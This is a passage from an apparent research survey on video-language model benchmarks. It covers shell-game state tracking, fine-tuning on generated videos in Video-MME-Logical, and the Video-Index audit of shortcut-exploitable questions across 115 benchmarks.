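### Solving the game with intermediate steps

VET-Bench scores have changed a great deal since March. In November, *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same videos and on longer cup games with 16 swaps.

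| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | 30 | 26 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, thinking first | 84 | 92 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking first | 96 | 100 | 34 |
| Molmo2, fine-tuned to write out positions | 92 | 90 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned to answer directly | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| RecurrentVLM | 100 | 100 | 91 |

The clearest benefit from thinking is in GPT-6 Sol, which scores no better than chance when it answers directly and 84% to 92% when it thinks first. Yu and colleagues' finding that more thinking doesn't help therefore applies to the models and tasks they tested, not to state tracking in general. Thinking seems to help only if the model can recognize the events. Gemini 3 Pro also reasoned step by step in March, but about swaps it had misread or invented.

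Some of the improvement since March may come from a difference in frame rate. Ye and colleagues sampled the videos at eight frames per second, while the earlier test used each model's highest supported frame rate or its default.

Molmo2 could track objects but did not use that ability when answering questions, which is another reason to look beyond perception. Liu and Lee found that it could already output an object's coordinates every half second when asked to track it. When asked where the object ended up, it answered immediately and did no better than chance. After they fine-tuned it on 300 text examples, without any video, to write out the coordinates first and answer from the last one, its score rose to 91%.

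Intermediate steps might matter for a theoretical reason. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so the final position depends on applying every swap in order. A transformer, the type of network in most of these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. Liu and Lee proved that tracking five or more identical objects is NC¹-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a class that theorists believe such a network can't fully solve in a single pass. If that belief is right, no such network can handle videos of every length unless it writes down intermediate results.

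The proof doesn't apply to three cups, and it doesn't rule out a network learning games of limited length. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B solved every five-swap game in a single step but was near chance with 16 swaps, twice as many as in the longest cup game it was trained on. Ye and colleagues found that the ball's position became readable one attention layer deeper for about every two additional swaps in their games. The model has eight such layers, and none was left after about ten swaps.

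RecurrentVLM is their modified version of the same model. Its attention layers reuse their own output from earlier frames when they process later ones, so the model can update the ball's position without generating any text. It scored 91% on the 16-swap games.

*Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) describes an agent that follows objects with separate tracking software and answers from the resulting paths. The agent solved both VET-Bench tasks with four models, including GPT-6.1. This contrasts with the results of the agents in the VSTAT trial, but a tracker suits the shell game unusually well because it can follow a cup. A question about successful passes also requires deciding what counts as a pass.

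These methods have not been shown to solve VSTAT's wider range of tasks, and improving state tracking can make a model worse at other tasks. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with and without their modification on the Perception Test's varied questions. The modified version scored 3.0 points higher on recognizing the state of something, but 7.7 points lower on the order of events and 1.8 points lower overall. It seems to keep the latest state but lose earlier details, which a retrieval task would need.

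## Video-MME-Logical: what fine-tuning on generated videos changes

Fine-tuned models solved short shell games but did much worse on longer ones. In *Video-MME-Logical*, released in June, Kwan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same limit across 25 kinds of task. They trained a small open-weight model on easy generated videos and tested it on harder ones. Its overall score rose from 11.9% to 39.2%, compared with 28.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such training, and 95.9% for people. On hard counting questions, though, the trained model scored 3.2% and Gemini scored 30.8%.

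### Exact answers at three levels of difficulty

Each task has its own program, which decides what appears in the video and how it changes, keeps a record of every change, and works out the answer from that record. The 25 tasks fall into five groups:

| Group | Tasks | Multiple choice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 8 | 3 | Which cup is the ball under at the end? |
| Counting | 5 | 0 | How many matching symbols appear over time? |
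| Ordering | 4 | 1 | Which word do the flashing letters spell? |
| Motion | 4 | 3 | How often do the paths of two moving points cross? |
| Structure | 4 | 2 | Which of four maps matches a route through a maze? |

The other 16 tasks ask for a number, a string of letters or a structured list, and the answer must match exactly. The benchmark has 50 questions per task at each of three levels, or 3,750 in total.

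Harder videos are longer and involve more steps. In the cup task, an easy video lasts 10 seconds and has four swaps, while a hard one lasts 20 seconds and has eight. That is about 2.5 seconds per swap at both levels, so a model that receives two frames per second gets about five frames of each swap. The hard cup videos therefore test whether a model can follow more swaps at the same speed.

### Zero-shot results and what guessing would earn

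Kwan and colleagues first tested the models zero-shot (without training on these tasks). The overall score weights the five groups equally.

| | Overall | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.6 | 35.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7 | 31.7 | 20.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open-weight) | 12.5 | 15.2 | 13.1 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open-weight) | 11.9 | 13.4 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
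| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking version | 6.6 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B (open-weight) | 2.4 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B (open-weight) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini's scores by level are recalculated here from its group scores. The paper reports them as 33.1%, 24.1% and 20.6%, but those figures weight every question equally, while the other models' figures do not. The tests predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

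The results table has no guessing baseline. The paper doesn't give the number of options for each task, and the Hugging Face data page doesn't list options as a separate field. The published examples show four options for three of the nine multiple-choice tasks. If all nine have four, random guessing would score 25% on them and roughly zero on the rest, or about 9% overall. Guessing small numbers on the counting questions could raise this slightly.

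When scores are normalised so that guessing (9%) is 0% and human performance is 100%, Gemini scores about 22% and GPT-5.4 about 16%. The best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scores 4%.

State tracking is the weakest group for both commercial models. Four of its eight tasks require a plain answer, and the other four require the intermediate steps. On the easy questions in the plain-answer tasks, Gemini scores 20% and GPT-5.4 scores 15%, while guessing would score about 19%. These figures come from subtracting the separately published results for the tasks that require steps from the group's overall results.

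The 9% estimate for guessing is probably too high for the hard level. On the plain state-tracking tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B's score falls from 22% on easy questions to 9.5% on hard ones. The model starts near the guessing level, so it has little tracking ability to lose. The hard questions may have more options, such as more cups, which would make guesses less likely to succeed and explain some of the decline.

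### Why some models score below guessing

LLaVA-Video-7B answered one of 3,750 questions correctly. About 1,350 of the questions are multiple choice, so random guessing on those alone would have given more than 300 correct answers. A score this far below chance suggests a problem with the answer format rather than a lack of ability, and the same model scored 36.7% on VSI-Bench.

Models are prompted to put their reasoning in one pair of tags and their final answer in another. The scoring program reads only the text inside the answer tags and requires an exact match, so a model that replies "The ball is under cup B" gets no credit. Kwan and colleagues don't report how many replies had a readable answer, so we can't tell what LLaVA-Video would have scored under a less strict rule.

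Answer format can have a large effect on scores. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) used two programs to score the same replies to QBench-Video, another video benchmark, from a model that had not seen the videos. The model scored 17.3% with the benchmark's own program, well below the 37% expected from chance, and 50.8% with a program that recognized more formats. Of the 868 replies, 562 were a letter in parentheses, which the benchmark's program did not accept.

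*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) compared marking rules on still-image benchmarks. Changing only how the marking program handled unreadable replies moved scores by up to 22 points. The change made no difference for models that always gave a clean option letter, so the problem rarely shows up among the strongest models.

A more lenient marking rule does not always recover a correct answer. Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 replies that contained no clear letter, all from one benchmark about industrial parts. In 17% of them, the model had stated the correct answer in words, which a rule that accepts only letters would mark wrong. But in 77%, the model had not chosen any option. They recommend that benchmarks report the share of unreadable replies and the scores under at least two marking rules.

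The format problem also affects Kwan and colleagues' comparison of models with and without thinking. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 11.9% in its ordinary version and 6.6% in its thinking version, and they conclude that a reasoning trace helps only if it is based on the right visual evidence. That may be true, but the thinking version answers only 3 of the 400 easy state-tracking questions correctly, where guessing would get about 37, so it must often fail to give a usable answer, perhaps because its reasoning runs too long. In one published example, about how many times a ball changes direction in a maze, the thinking version answers "A" and GPT-5.4 answers "C", although the question has no options.

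### Training on easy videos

For the training experiment, Kwan and colleagues generated 500,000 more examples, all at the easy level, and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on samples of five sizes. One version of the training taught the model to give only the answer, and the other taught it to write out the reasoning first. GPT-5.4 drafted the reasoning from the video, the program's record and the correct answer, and the team then curated ten templates for each task.

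| Training examples | Answer only, overall | With reasoning, overall | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| 25,000 | 23.9 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 35.2 | 28.4 |
| 125,000 | 28.9 | 36.9 | 52.5 | 32.6 | 25.6 |
| 250,000 | 30.4 | 36.9 | 53.6 | 33.2 | 24.0 |
| 375,000 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 54.8 | 34.7 | 28.1 |
| 500,000 | 27.3 | 37.7 | 52.0 | 34.0 | 27.0 |

The last three columns show results for the version with reasoning. The first 25,000 examples raised its overall score by almost 25 points, enough to pass both commercial models. Training on fifteen times as much data added only 2.4 more points. The drop from 39.2% to 37.7% at 500,000 examples is small enough to be due to chance in the training run or the questions, so it doesn't show that more data does harm.

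Learning the answer format must account for some of the initial jump. Eight of the 25 tasks require a structured list of intermediate steps, and before fine-tuning, the model got none of those 1,200 questions right. The paper doesn't report gains on these tasks separately from gains on the other 17. The training settings also list an unspecified number of still-image reasoning examples, so the model may have seen more data than the table shows.

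The version that learned to write out its reasoning did better at every training-set size, by 13 points with 25,000 examples and almost 9 points with 375,000. In a more extreme case, Liu and Lee trained the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 shell-game videos with only the final answers, and after 60 passes through the data it still did no better than guessing. Later results on VET-Bench showed that answer-only training can work with more data or a different model, but written steps seem to make these tasks much easier to learn.

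### What carries over to harder videos

Increasing the training set from 25,000 to 375,000 examples raises the score on easy questions by 8 points, while the scores on medium and hard questions stay about the same. The extra data made the model better at the kind of video it had trained on. Scores on hard questions vary widely between groups, which the average doesn't show. Each cell below gives the easy score followed by the hard score.

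| | State tracking | Counting | Ordering | Motion | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0 / 4.8 | 9.6 / 0.4 | 18.0 / 19.5 | 12.0 / 12.5 | 16.5 / 11.0 |
| 25,000 examples | 37.8 / 6.5 | 43.6 / 20.4 | 50.5 / 34.5 | 60.0 / 53.0 | 41.5 / 27.5 |
| 375,000 examples | 40.2 / 4.2 | 41.6 / 3.2 | 60.5 / 37.0 | 82.5 / 69.5 | 49.0 / 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 / 3.0 | 58.4 / 30.8 | 38.5 / 32.5 | 35.5 / 35.5 | 32.0 / 16.5 |

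On the motion tasks, most of what the fine-tuned model learned carries over, and these tasks account for 8.4 points of its 10.6-point overall lead over Gemini. On state tracking, the gain almost disappears when the videos get harder. The model scores 7.5% at the medium level and 4.2% at the hard level, no better than before training.

More swaps would lower the score even if the model had learned a sound method. If it read each swap correctly 80% of the time, it would follow all four swaps in 41% of easy cup videos and all eight in 17% of hard ones. The trained model's state-tracking score falls from 40% to 4%, a steeper drop than this calculation predicts. The comparison is rough because the state-tracking group contains eight different tasks, but it suggests that the model learned something specific to short videos.

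In counting, more training data made the model worse at the hard level. With 25,000 examples, it got 51 of the 250 hard questions right, and with 375,000 it got 8. Its score on easy counting barely changed. The model may have learned to give small answers because easy videos have small totals, and more training may have strengthened that tendency. The paper doesn't publish the model's wrong answers, so readers can't check whether they cluster in the range of the easy totals.

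Experiments on still images suggest a general difference between tasks that require adding up steps and tasks that require finding something. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to say whether the number of pressed switches in a picture was odd or even, using pictures of 2 to 10 switches. The model did well on pictures like those in training but much worse on pictures with 11 to 20 switches. When trained instead to find a red "L" among red "T"s and green "L"s, it still did well with far more letters than it had trained on.

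A task with mathematical graphs shows the same difference. Madan and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model to find where a curve crosses the horizontal axis. Adding graphs to search through lowered its accuracy from 57% to 50%, and adding crossings to find lowered it to 33%.

They attribute such failures to shortcuts that a model can learn when it processes the whole picture at once. For example, it can recognize the overall look of six pressed switches without learning a procedure that also works for sixteen. Their own small model processed one part of the picture at a time, updated a stored state after each part, and stayed highly accurate on the longer switch problems.

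Most of the motion tasks in Video-MME-Logical should carry over to longer videos. Unlike the cup task, deciding which object moves faster or where a picture's center of rotation is doesn't take more steps when the video is longer.

### Training with the visual encoder frozen

Kwan and colleagues trained only the language model and froze the visual encoder and the layer that connects the two, so the encoder's output for a given frame did not change. If the gains depend on the video, they must come from information that was already in that output but that the language model had not used. The 82.5% on easy motion tasks suggests that the output contained plenty of this information.

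However, Kwan and colleagues don't report testing the trained models without the video. On VSI-Bench, a model could get a large part of its improvement from patterns in generated questions. An even spread of correct answers would make that difficult here, but they don't say how even the spread is.

Freezing the encoder also limits what training can achieve. If the encoder's output doesn't distinguish a swap from one cup passing in front of another, more examples won't teach the model to tell them apart. VSTAT's results pointed to perception as the main obstacle in tracking tasks, and this experiment left the first stage of perception unchanged. The plateau after 25,000 examples therefore may not apply to a method that also trains the encoder.

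The encoder probably isn't the main reason for the gap between easy and hard cup videos, since both show each swap for about the same time. Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, found that the form of the input also matters. They trained models to read out 5 to 10 numbers from a table and tested them on 25 to 30. A model trained and tested on tables written as text scored 80%, while one trained and tested on images of the tables scored 20%. Teaching the model to convert the image to text first reduced this difference. So the language model could extend the procedure to longer sequences, but far less reliably from images. Video-MME-Logical has no text version, so it can't support the same comparison.

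Kwan and colleagues list the size of their model as a limitation. They trained only an 8-billion-parameter model, and larger ones may gain more from additional data.

### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

In eight of the tasks, the model must list the steps themselves, such as every swap in a cup video or every symbol in order of appearance. The list must match the program's record exactly. The table again gives easy scores followed by hard ones, and the overall score also includes the medium level.

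| | Overall | State tracking | Counting | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.1 | 99.0 / 93.5 | 97.0 / 94.0 | 99.0 / 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.4 | 2.5 / 0.0 | 63.0 / 9.0 | 27.0 / 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8 | 8.0 / 0.5 | 35.0 / 10.0 | 13.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, thinking version (open-weight) | 3.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 0.0 | 16.0 / 1.0 |

GPT-5.4 beats Gemini on these eight tasks, although Gemini leads on the benchmark as a whole. The paper's comparison understates this reversal because its main scores include the eight tasks. On easy counting questions that require only a number, Gemini scores 74% and GPT-5.4 scores 52%. On those that require the steps, Gemini scores 35% and GPT-5.4 scores 63%.

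Kwan and colleagues conclude that a good final-answer score can hide a failure to produce the right steps. This is plausible, since errors can cancel out in a count but not in a list. Formatting may also contribute to the reversal. Although the marking program converts lists to a standard form before comparing them, they acknowledge that it may still reject a correct list written in an unexpected way. Without examples of Gemini's rejected lists, it isn't clear how much of the reversal comes from formatting rather than perception.

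In one published example of a state-tracking task, GPT-5.4 gives the ball's correct final position but lists the wrong swaps. With four cups, a model that has lost track of the ball will still pick the right cup a quarter of the time by guessing, so such cases should be common. Gemini lists the wrong number of steps in the same example. The model trained on 375,000 examples gets both the swaps and the answer right, and Video-MME-Logical presents this as genuine reasoning.

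In a second cup example, the trained model lists five swaps with exact times and screen coordinates but concludes that the ball is under cup C, when the correct answer is A. Each position it gives follows correctly from the swap before it, so the mistake must be in the swaps it lists. The paper gives no separate scores for the trained models on the eight tasks that ask for steps, so it's unclear which of the two examples is more typical.

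### From generated to natural video

The remaining limitation that Video-MME-Logical states is that generated videos differ from natural ones in appearance, variety and ambiguity. It uses generated videos because exact records of every step are hard to produce for natural video at this scale. It does not test whether its trained models also improved on natural video.

A similar experiment suggests that some of the benefit can carry over. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable Temporal Primitives for Video Reasoning via Synthetic Videos*, trained the same Qwen3-VL-8B on about 14,000 generated examples and 1,000 natural ones. The generated videos showed moving shapes, shell games and sliding puzzles. They trained the model first on written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

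The model's scores rose by 0.7 to 4.9 points on all 12 question-answering benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues report for it. The largest gain was on TOMATO, a test of reasoning about motion and change, where its score rose from 33.2% to 38.1%. On TVBench it rose only from 54.0% to 54.7%, which could be chance. These gains are far smaller than the 25-point gain that Kwan and colleagues' model made on its own benchmark after training on 25,000 examples.

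## Video-Index: an audit of 115 video benchmarks

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far by studying one benchmark at a time. In October 2026, Song and colleagues published an audit that tests the same series of shortcuts on 115 English multiple-choice benchmarks, including several from earlier sections. A shortcut that uses no frames scores about as well as a commercial model that sees the video on 35 of the benchmarks, while none of the shortcuts comes that close on 38 others.

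The audit also used the shortcuts to select 840 hard questions, which were released as Video-Index. Claude Opus 5 leads every open-weight model on these questions by more than 37 points. Its lead is only 8 points on a comparison set without this filtering, so the size of the lead depends heavily on how the questions were selected.

### Five levels of access

Song and colleagues measured each benchmark's exploitability, which is the best shortcut's margin over chance:

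exploitability = accuracy of the best shortcut − chance accuracy

If random choice scores 25% and the best shortcut scores 40%, exploitability is 15 points. Video-Index measures exploitability at five levels. Each level keeps the previous level's shortcuts and adds more, so exploitability can only stay the same or rise from one level to the next.

| Level | What the shortcut uses | Who or what answers | Benchmarks that first break here |
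|---|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options alone | Claude Opus 5, or a program that always picks the most common position | 17 |
| Text | The question and options | Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 5 | 13 |
| Other items | Questions and answers from the rest of the test | Programs that copy or learn from similar questions | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or a caption for each of 32 frames | Gemini 3.5 Flash for the frame, Claude Opus 5 for the captions | 27 |
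| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | Gemini 3.5 Flash or Qwen3-VL-8B | 15 |
| None | | | 38 |

The wording of the options can reveal the answer. One question in ExAct, a benchmark about physical skills, offers five pieces of advice on basketball shooting as options. Four refer to "the player" and give a reason for the advice, while the correct one refers to "the participant" and gives no reason. Claude picked the correct option without seeing the question, as it did for 240 of the 300 sampled ExAct questions.

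The text of the question narrows the choice further. One MMR-V question asks for a suitable title for a video. Ten of the eleven options are generic titles about technology or society, and the other names an episode of the series *Black Mirror*. Both text-only models correctly chose the *Black Mirror* option. On VAU-Bench, which covers unusual events in videos, a text-only model scored 96.0%.

The third level uses repetition within a test. TimeScope uses the same question, options and answer for a three-minute video and an hour-long one, so a program that stores the first answer can reuse it for the second. This is a simpler version of what Brown and colleagues did with VSI-Bench, where they trained a blind model on test questions.

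For the captions at the fourth level, a small model described each of 32 frames in a sentence without seeing the question, and Claude read the sentences in order. This shortcut provides more information than the name "frame level" suggests, because a reader can follow a story from 32 descriptions in sequence. When captions match the full score, the questions don't need visual details that the captions leave out, but they may still need events from throughout the video.

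### When a benchmark counts as broken

A benchmark breaks at the first level where exploitability comes within 5 points of a reference model's margin over chance. The reference is usually Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. Suppose random choice scores 25% and Gemini scores 70%. Gemini's margin is 45 points, so the benchmark breaks once exploitability reaches 40. The last column shows the case where a weaker reference model scores 56%, which lowers the limit to 26.

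| Level | Best shortcut so far | Exploitability | Reference at 70% | Reference at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 38% | 13 | Holds | Holds |
| Text | 52% | 27 | Holds | Breaks |
| Other items | 55% | 30 | Holds | |
| Frame | 66% | 41 | Breaks | |

The questions and shortcuts are the same in both columns, so the break moves from the frame level to the text level only because the reference model is weaker.

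In the extreme case, a benchmark counts as broken because the reference model can't do the task. On HourVideo, which uses hour-long first-person videos, Gemini scored 21.2%, where chance is 20%. The options alone raised accuracy by about 3 points, so HourVideo counts as broken at the first level even though its options reveal almost nothing. Song and colleagues note that first-level breaks are especially common when the reference model scores close to chance.

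The same effect appears in benchmarks from earlier sections. The middle columns give exploitability in points. The audit covers only multiple-choice questions, so it excludes the numerical tasks of VSI-Bench, ReVSI and VSTAT.

| Benchmark | Options | Text | Frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNBench | 2 | 2 | 27 | Survives |
| TVBench | 2 | 7 | 16 | Survives |
| VSI-Bench | 7 | 9 | 23 | Survives |
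| ReVSI | 3 | 13 | 13 | Breaks at order |
| MVBench | 8 | 18 | 34 | Breaks at order |
| VSTAT | 10 | 15 | 18 | Breaks at frame |
| OVO-S-Bench | 13 | 13 | 16 | Breaks at options |
| VSI-Super-Wild | 4 | 5 | 5 | Breaks at options |

VSI-Super-Wild has the lowest exploitability at the frame level, yet it is among the first benchmarks to break, because Gemini scores only 32.5% on it, where chance is 25%. MVBench has the highest exploitability but does not break until the last level, because Gemini scores 68.9%. Exploitability is the better measure of how much a shortcut can add to a score, since the breaking level also depends on how well Gemini does.

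A benchmark that survives the audit may still be exploitable. VSI-Bench survives by 2.7 points, and the audit's programs that learn from other items are much weaker than the blind model that Brown and colleagues trained. Unlike NoSense, the audit also has no program that searches every frame for a named object. Song and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds on exploitability.

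They reran the count under other settings:

| Setting | Break before any frame is seen | Survive |
|---|---|---|
| Main audit | 35 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 as the reference model | 31 | 48 |
| Tolerance of 3 points instead of 5 | 33 | 45 |
| Tolerance of 8 points | 49 | 19 |
| Only shortcuts relevant to the benchmark's claim | 29 | 53 |

The last row omits tests that some benchmarks were not designed to pass. A benchmark about professional knowledge may reasonably contain questions that an expert could answer without the video, and one about recognizing objects need not depend on the order of frames. All 15 benchmarks that first break at the order level are outside the temporal group, so they survive under this rule. Under most settings, about 30 benchmarks break before any frame is shown, but the number that survive ranges from 19 to 53.

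### Equal scores on different questions

Even if a shortcut matches a model's score with the full input, the model may not be using that shortcut, because the two could be getting different questions right. Song and colleagues tested models with and without video on the same questions, so it is possible to check whether the correct answers overlap.

IntPhys 2 asks two-option questions about physical events in computer-generated scenes. The model answered only 15 more of the 298 questions correctly with video than without it, but on 221 questions it was right in exactly one of the two conditions. Both scores were close to the 50% expected by chance, so their similarity is not evidence that the model used the same method in both conditions.

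On ALLVB, a large benchmark of long videos, the model scored 73.3% without video and 72.7% with it, and its two answers were both right or both wrong on 242 of 300 questions. As with the fine-tuned models on VSI-Bench, this agreement doesn't show whether the model used the text or the video. To find out, researchers have to change the video so that the right answer changes, as *ReVSI* did.

Video can also lead a model away from a correct guess. Across the audit, a blind model correctly answered 21% of the questions that the reference models got wrong with video.

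### Shuffled frames and well-chosen frames

On the 51 benchmarks that reached the order level and had complete results, shuffling the frames left a median 96% of the full-video score. Showing only a continuous tenth of the video left 78%. These percentages include correct guesses, so on a four-option test, a model that fell from 40% to chance (25%) would still keep 63% of its score.

Benchmarks varied widely around the median. Scores after shuffling were 48% of the original on TVBench, 54% on VSI-Bench and 71% on VNBench. These benchmarks contain many questions about order or direction, and shuffling the frames destroys the information the model needs to answer them. Questions in general benchmarks are often about what someone did or what an object was, which shuffled frames still show.

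A small loss from shuffling can also mean that the model never followed the order of the frames. On VSTAT's multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38% without video, 41% with 32 ordered frames and 40% with shuffled ones. Shuffling barely changed its score, even though finding the ball in a shell game requires seeing the frames in order. Shuffling measures how much a particular model uses order. It shows how much the questions require order only if the model can answer them when the frames are in order.

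Ok and Lee (2026), in *TEMPCORE*, asked whether it matters which frames a model gets. They used an image encoder to rank each video's frames by similarity to the question and correct answer, then gave models either the 32 most relevant frames or the 32 least relevant. They tested eight open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights on six benchmarks. For each question, the sensitivity score is the average over the models of

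(1 if right with relevant frames, otherwise 0) − (1 if right with irrelevant frames, otherwise 0)

A question counts as sensitive to frame choice if its score is above 0.15. With eight models, at least two more must answer it correctly with the relevant frames than with the irrelevant ones.

Relevant frames raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points on short-video benchmarks and 10.2 on long-video ones. Only 5.6% of MVBench questions were sensitive, compared with 30% for Video-MME and 36% for MLVU, another long-video test. Ok and Lee also required that models do badly without frames, which left between 5.5% and 31% of questions, depending on the benchmark. They call the remaining questions temporally sensitive, but a retrieval question that depends on one frame would qualify even though the order of events is irrelevant to it.

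These shares probably also understate what the questions require. A question counts as insensitive if all eight models fail with both sets of frames, so a counting task that is too hard for small models looks like one where the frames don't matter. Ok and Lee describe their measure as capturing how frame selection affects models, which may differ from whether a question needs reasoning about time.

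Both studies found that many questions, particularly about short clips, don't depend on seeing particular moments in order, but that long videos are different. Of the 30 audited benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes, scores on 18 rose by 5 points or more when the reference model received more than 32 frames, the smallest budget.

### Video-MME and Video-MME-v2

Video-MME, from 2024, is a widely used general benchmark with four options per question. Video-MME-v2, from 2026, usually has eight, which lowers chance accuracy to 12.7%. The table gives the audit's scores on a 300-question sample of each.

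| | No video | One frame | 32 frames | 128 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, commercial models | 56.7 | 56.7 | 70.2 | 81 |
| Video-MME, Qwen3-VL-8B | 40 | 42 | 66 | 69 |
| Video-MME-v2, commercial models | 29.3 | 28.0 | 36.4 | 46 |
| Video-MME-v2, Qwen3-VL-8B | 17 | 19 | 28 | 32 |

On both Video-MME and Video-MME-v2, adding one frame to the question text barely raises scores, while adding 32 frames raises them considerably. The rows for commercial models understate the gain because they seem to mix models. The scores with 32 and 128 frames match those of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but a separate same-model comparison implies that Gemini's blind scores, from the question text alone, were about 52% and 19%. The higher blind scores in the table are probably Claude Opus 5's. If so, 32 frames raised Gemini's scores by about 19 points on Video-MME and 17 on Video-MME-v2, and raised Claude's by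 similar amounts, to 80.0% and 48.0%.

Both benchmarks fail the audit, but the evidence against Video-MME-v2 is weak. It fails at the frame level because Claude scored 35.3% from captions, close to Gemini's 36.4% from frames. But Gemini scored 28% higher, relative to its ordinary score, when the same frames were shuffled. Shuffling adds no information, so something probably went wrong in the ordered run, where 16% of the questions have no scored answer. Claude scored 48.0% when given the frames, well above its own score from captions.

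### Whether newer benchmarks are worse

Five of the 26 benchmarks released through 2024 (19%) break before the model sees any frame, compared with 30 of the 89 released in 2025 and 2026 (34%). Song and colleagues conclude that newer benchmarks break earlier. They suggest that one cause may be the use of language models to write or refine questions, which can make it possible to work out the answer from the text.

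There are so few older benchmarks that the difference of about 14 points has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The evidence is stronger when the text and other-items levels are combined, with 1 older benchmark breaking at these levels and 17 newer ones. A split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time if release year made no difference. But the median blind margin over chance, using text alone, has not risen steadily. It was 14 points for benchmarks from 2023, 8 for 2024, 21 for 2025 and 13 for 2026.

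The proposed cause is plausible. For *DementiaCare-Bench*, Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues (2026) had language models write questions about training videos for dementia caregivers, working from a text record of each clip. The models were supposed to make 77.7% of the questions depend on ordered frames. GPT-4o then tried each question with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. Only 34.8% needed the ordered frames, and 49.8% needed no frames. Sheikholeslami and colleagues explain that a question written from a description of events tends to be answerable from text.

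That experiment has no human-written questions for comparison, so it can't show that language models write worse questions than people do. It also discarded questions that GPT-4o answered incorrectly even with ordered frames, and some of those may have depended on the video most.

### Repeated questions

In 63 of the 115 benchmarks, near-duplicate questions make up at least half of the items. They make up 98% of VSI-Bench, compared with 5% of Video-MME. Mostly, these questions have nearly the same wording, as when a program fills in a template. They can still be different problems, since "How many chairs are in this room?" can have a different answer in each room. Only 1.1% of the sampled items were true duplicates, with the same video, options and answer.

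Song and colleagues also estimate how much variety 200 questions contain. They multiply the similarity of two questions' videos by the similarity of their wording, do this for every pair, and compute

effective size = exp(−Σ λₖ log λₖ)

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the resulting table divided by the number of questions. If 200 questions fall into four equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, there are four nonzero eigenvalues of 1/4 and the effective size is 4. If all 200 are unrelated, it is 200.

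Effective size describes how varied a benchmark's questions are. The median benchmark has an effective size of 32, while Video-MME has 53, VSI-Bench 15 and VSTAT 12. The margin of error should still be calculated from the actual number of questions, because a model may get one chair-counting question right and the next one wrong. Repetition does affect average accuracy, which changed by more than a point on 93 benchmarks when Song and colleagues gave less weight to questions with many near-duplicates.

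### Choosing 840 hard questions

To build Video-Index, Song and colleagues first removed every question that Qwen3-VL-8B answered from the options, the text or a single frame. They also removed questions that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B answered from 32 frames, whether shuffled or in order. These steps removed 76% of the distinct questions and left about 62,000.

They then ranked the remaining questions by how far the best of these five attempts was from the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 checked the hardest candidates against the frames, and the team dropped those where the model judged another option visibly correct. The final set has 210 questions in each of four groups: perception, time, space, and reasoning.

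One question uses video from a camera worn by a shopper in a furniture store. The model must say how many price tags the shopper has touched since closing a nightstand drawer, so it has to find when the drawer closed and count from there. The answer is four, and none of the models Song and colleagues list for this example got it right.

In the main comparison, every model received up to 512 small frames. The table also gives scores on a separate set of about 830 questions from 107 benchmarks. The team did not filter out questions the Qwen models could answer from this set.

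| | Video-Index, with video | Video-Index, blind | Unfiltered set, with video | Unfiltered set, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8 | 21.3 | 66.7 | 48.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 19.0 | 4.8 | 58.8 | 40.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 15.2 | 4.4 | 56.4 | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 14.2 | 1.8 | 54.5 | 36.5 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 11.3 | 5.3 | 50.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.5 | 1.4 | 55.1 | 39.1 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 70.6% with tools for searching, cropping and enlarging the video. Video-Index reports that tools added 19.8 points on matched questions, though the overall scores with and without tools differ by only 13.8 points. Part of the gain may come from better input, because the agents could use the stored videos at two frames per second and zoom in on details. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the agents, at 79.3%. None of the open-weight models was tested with tools.

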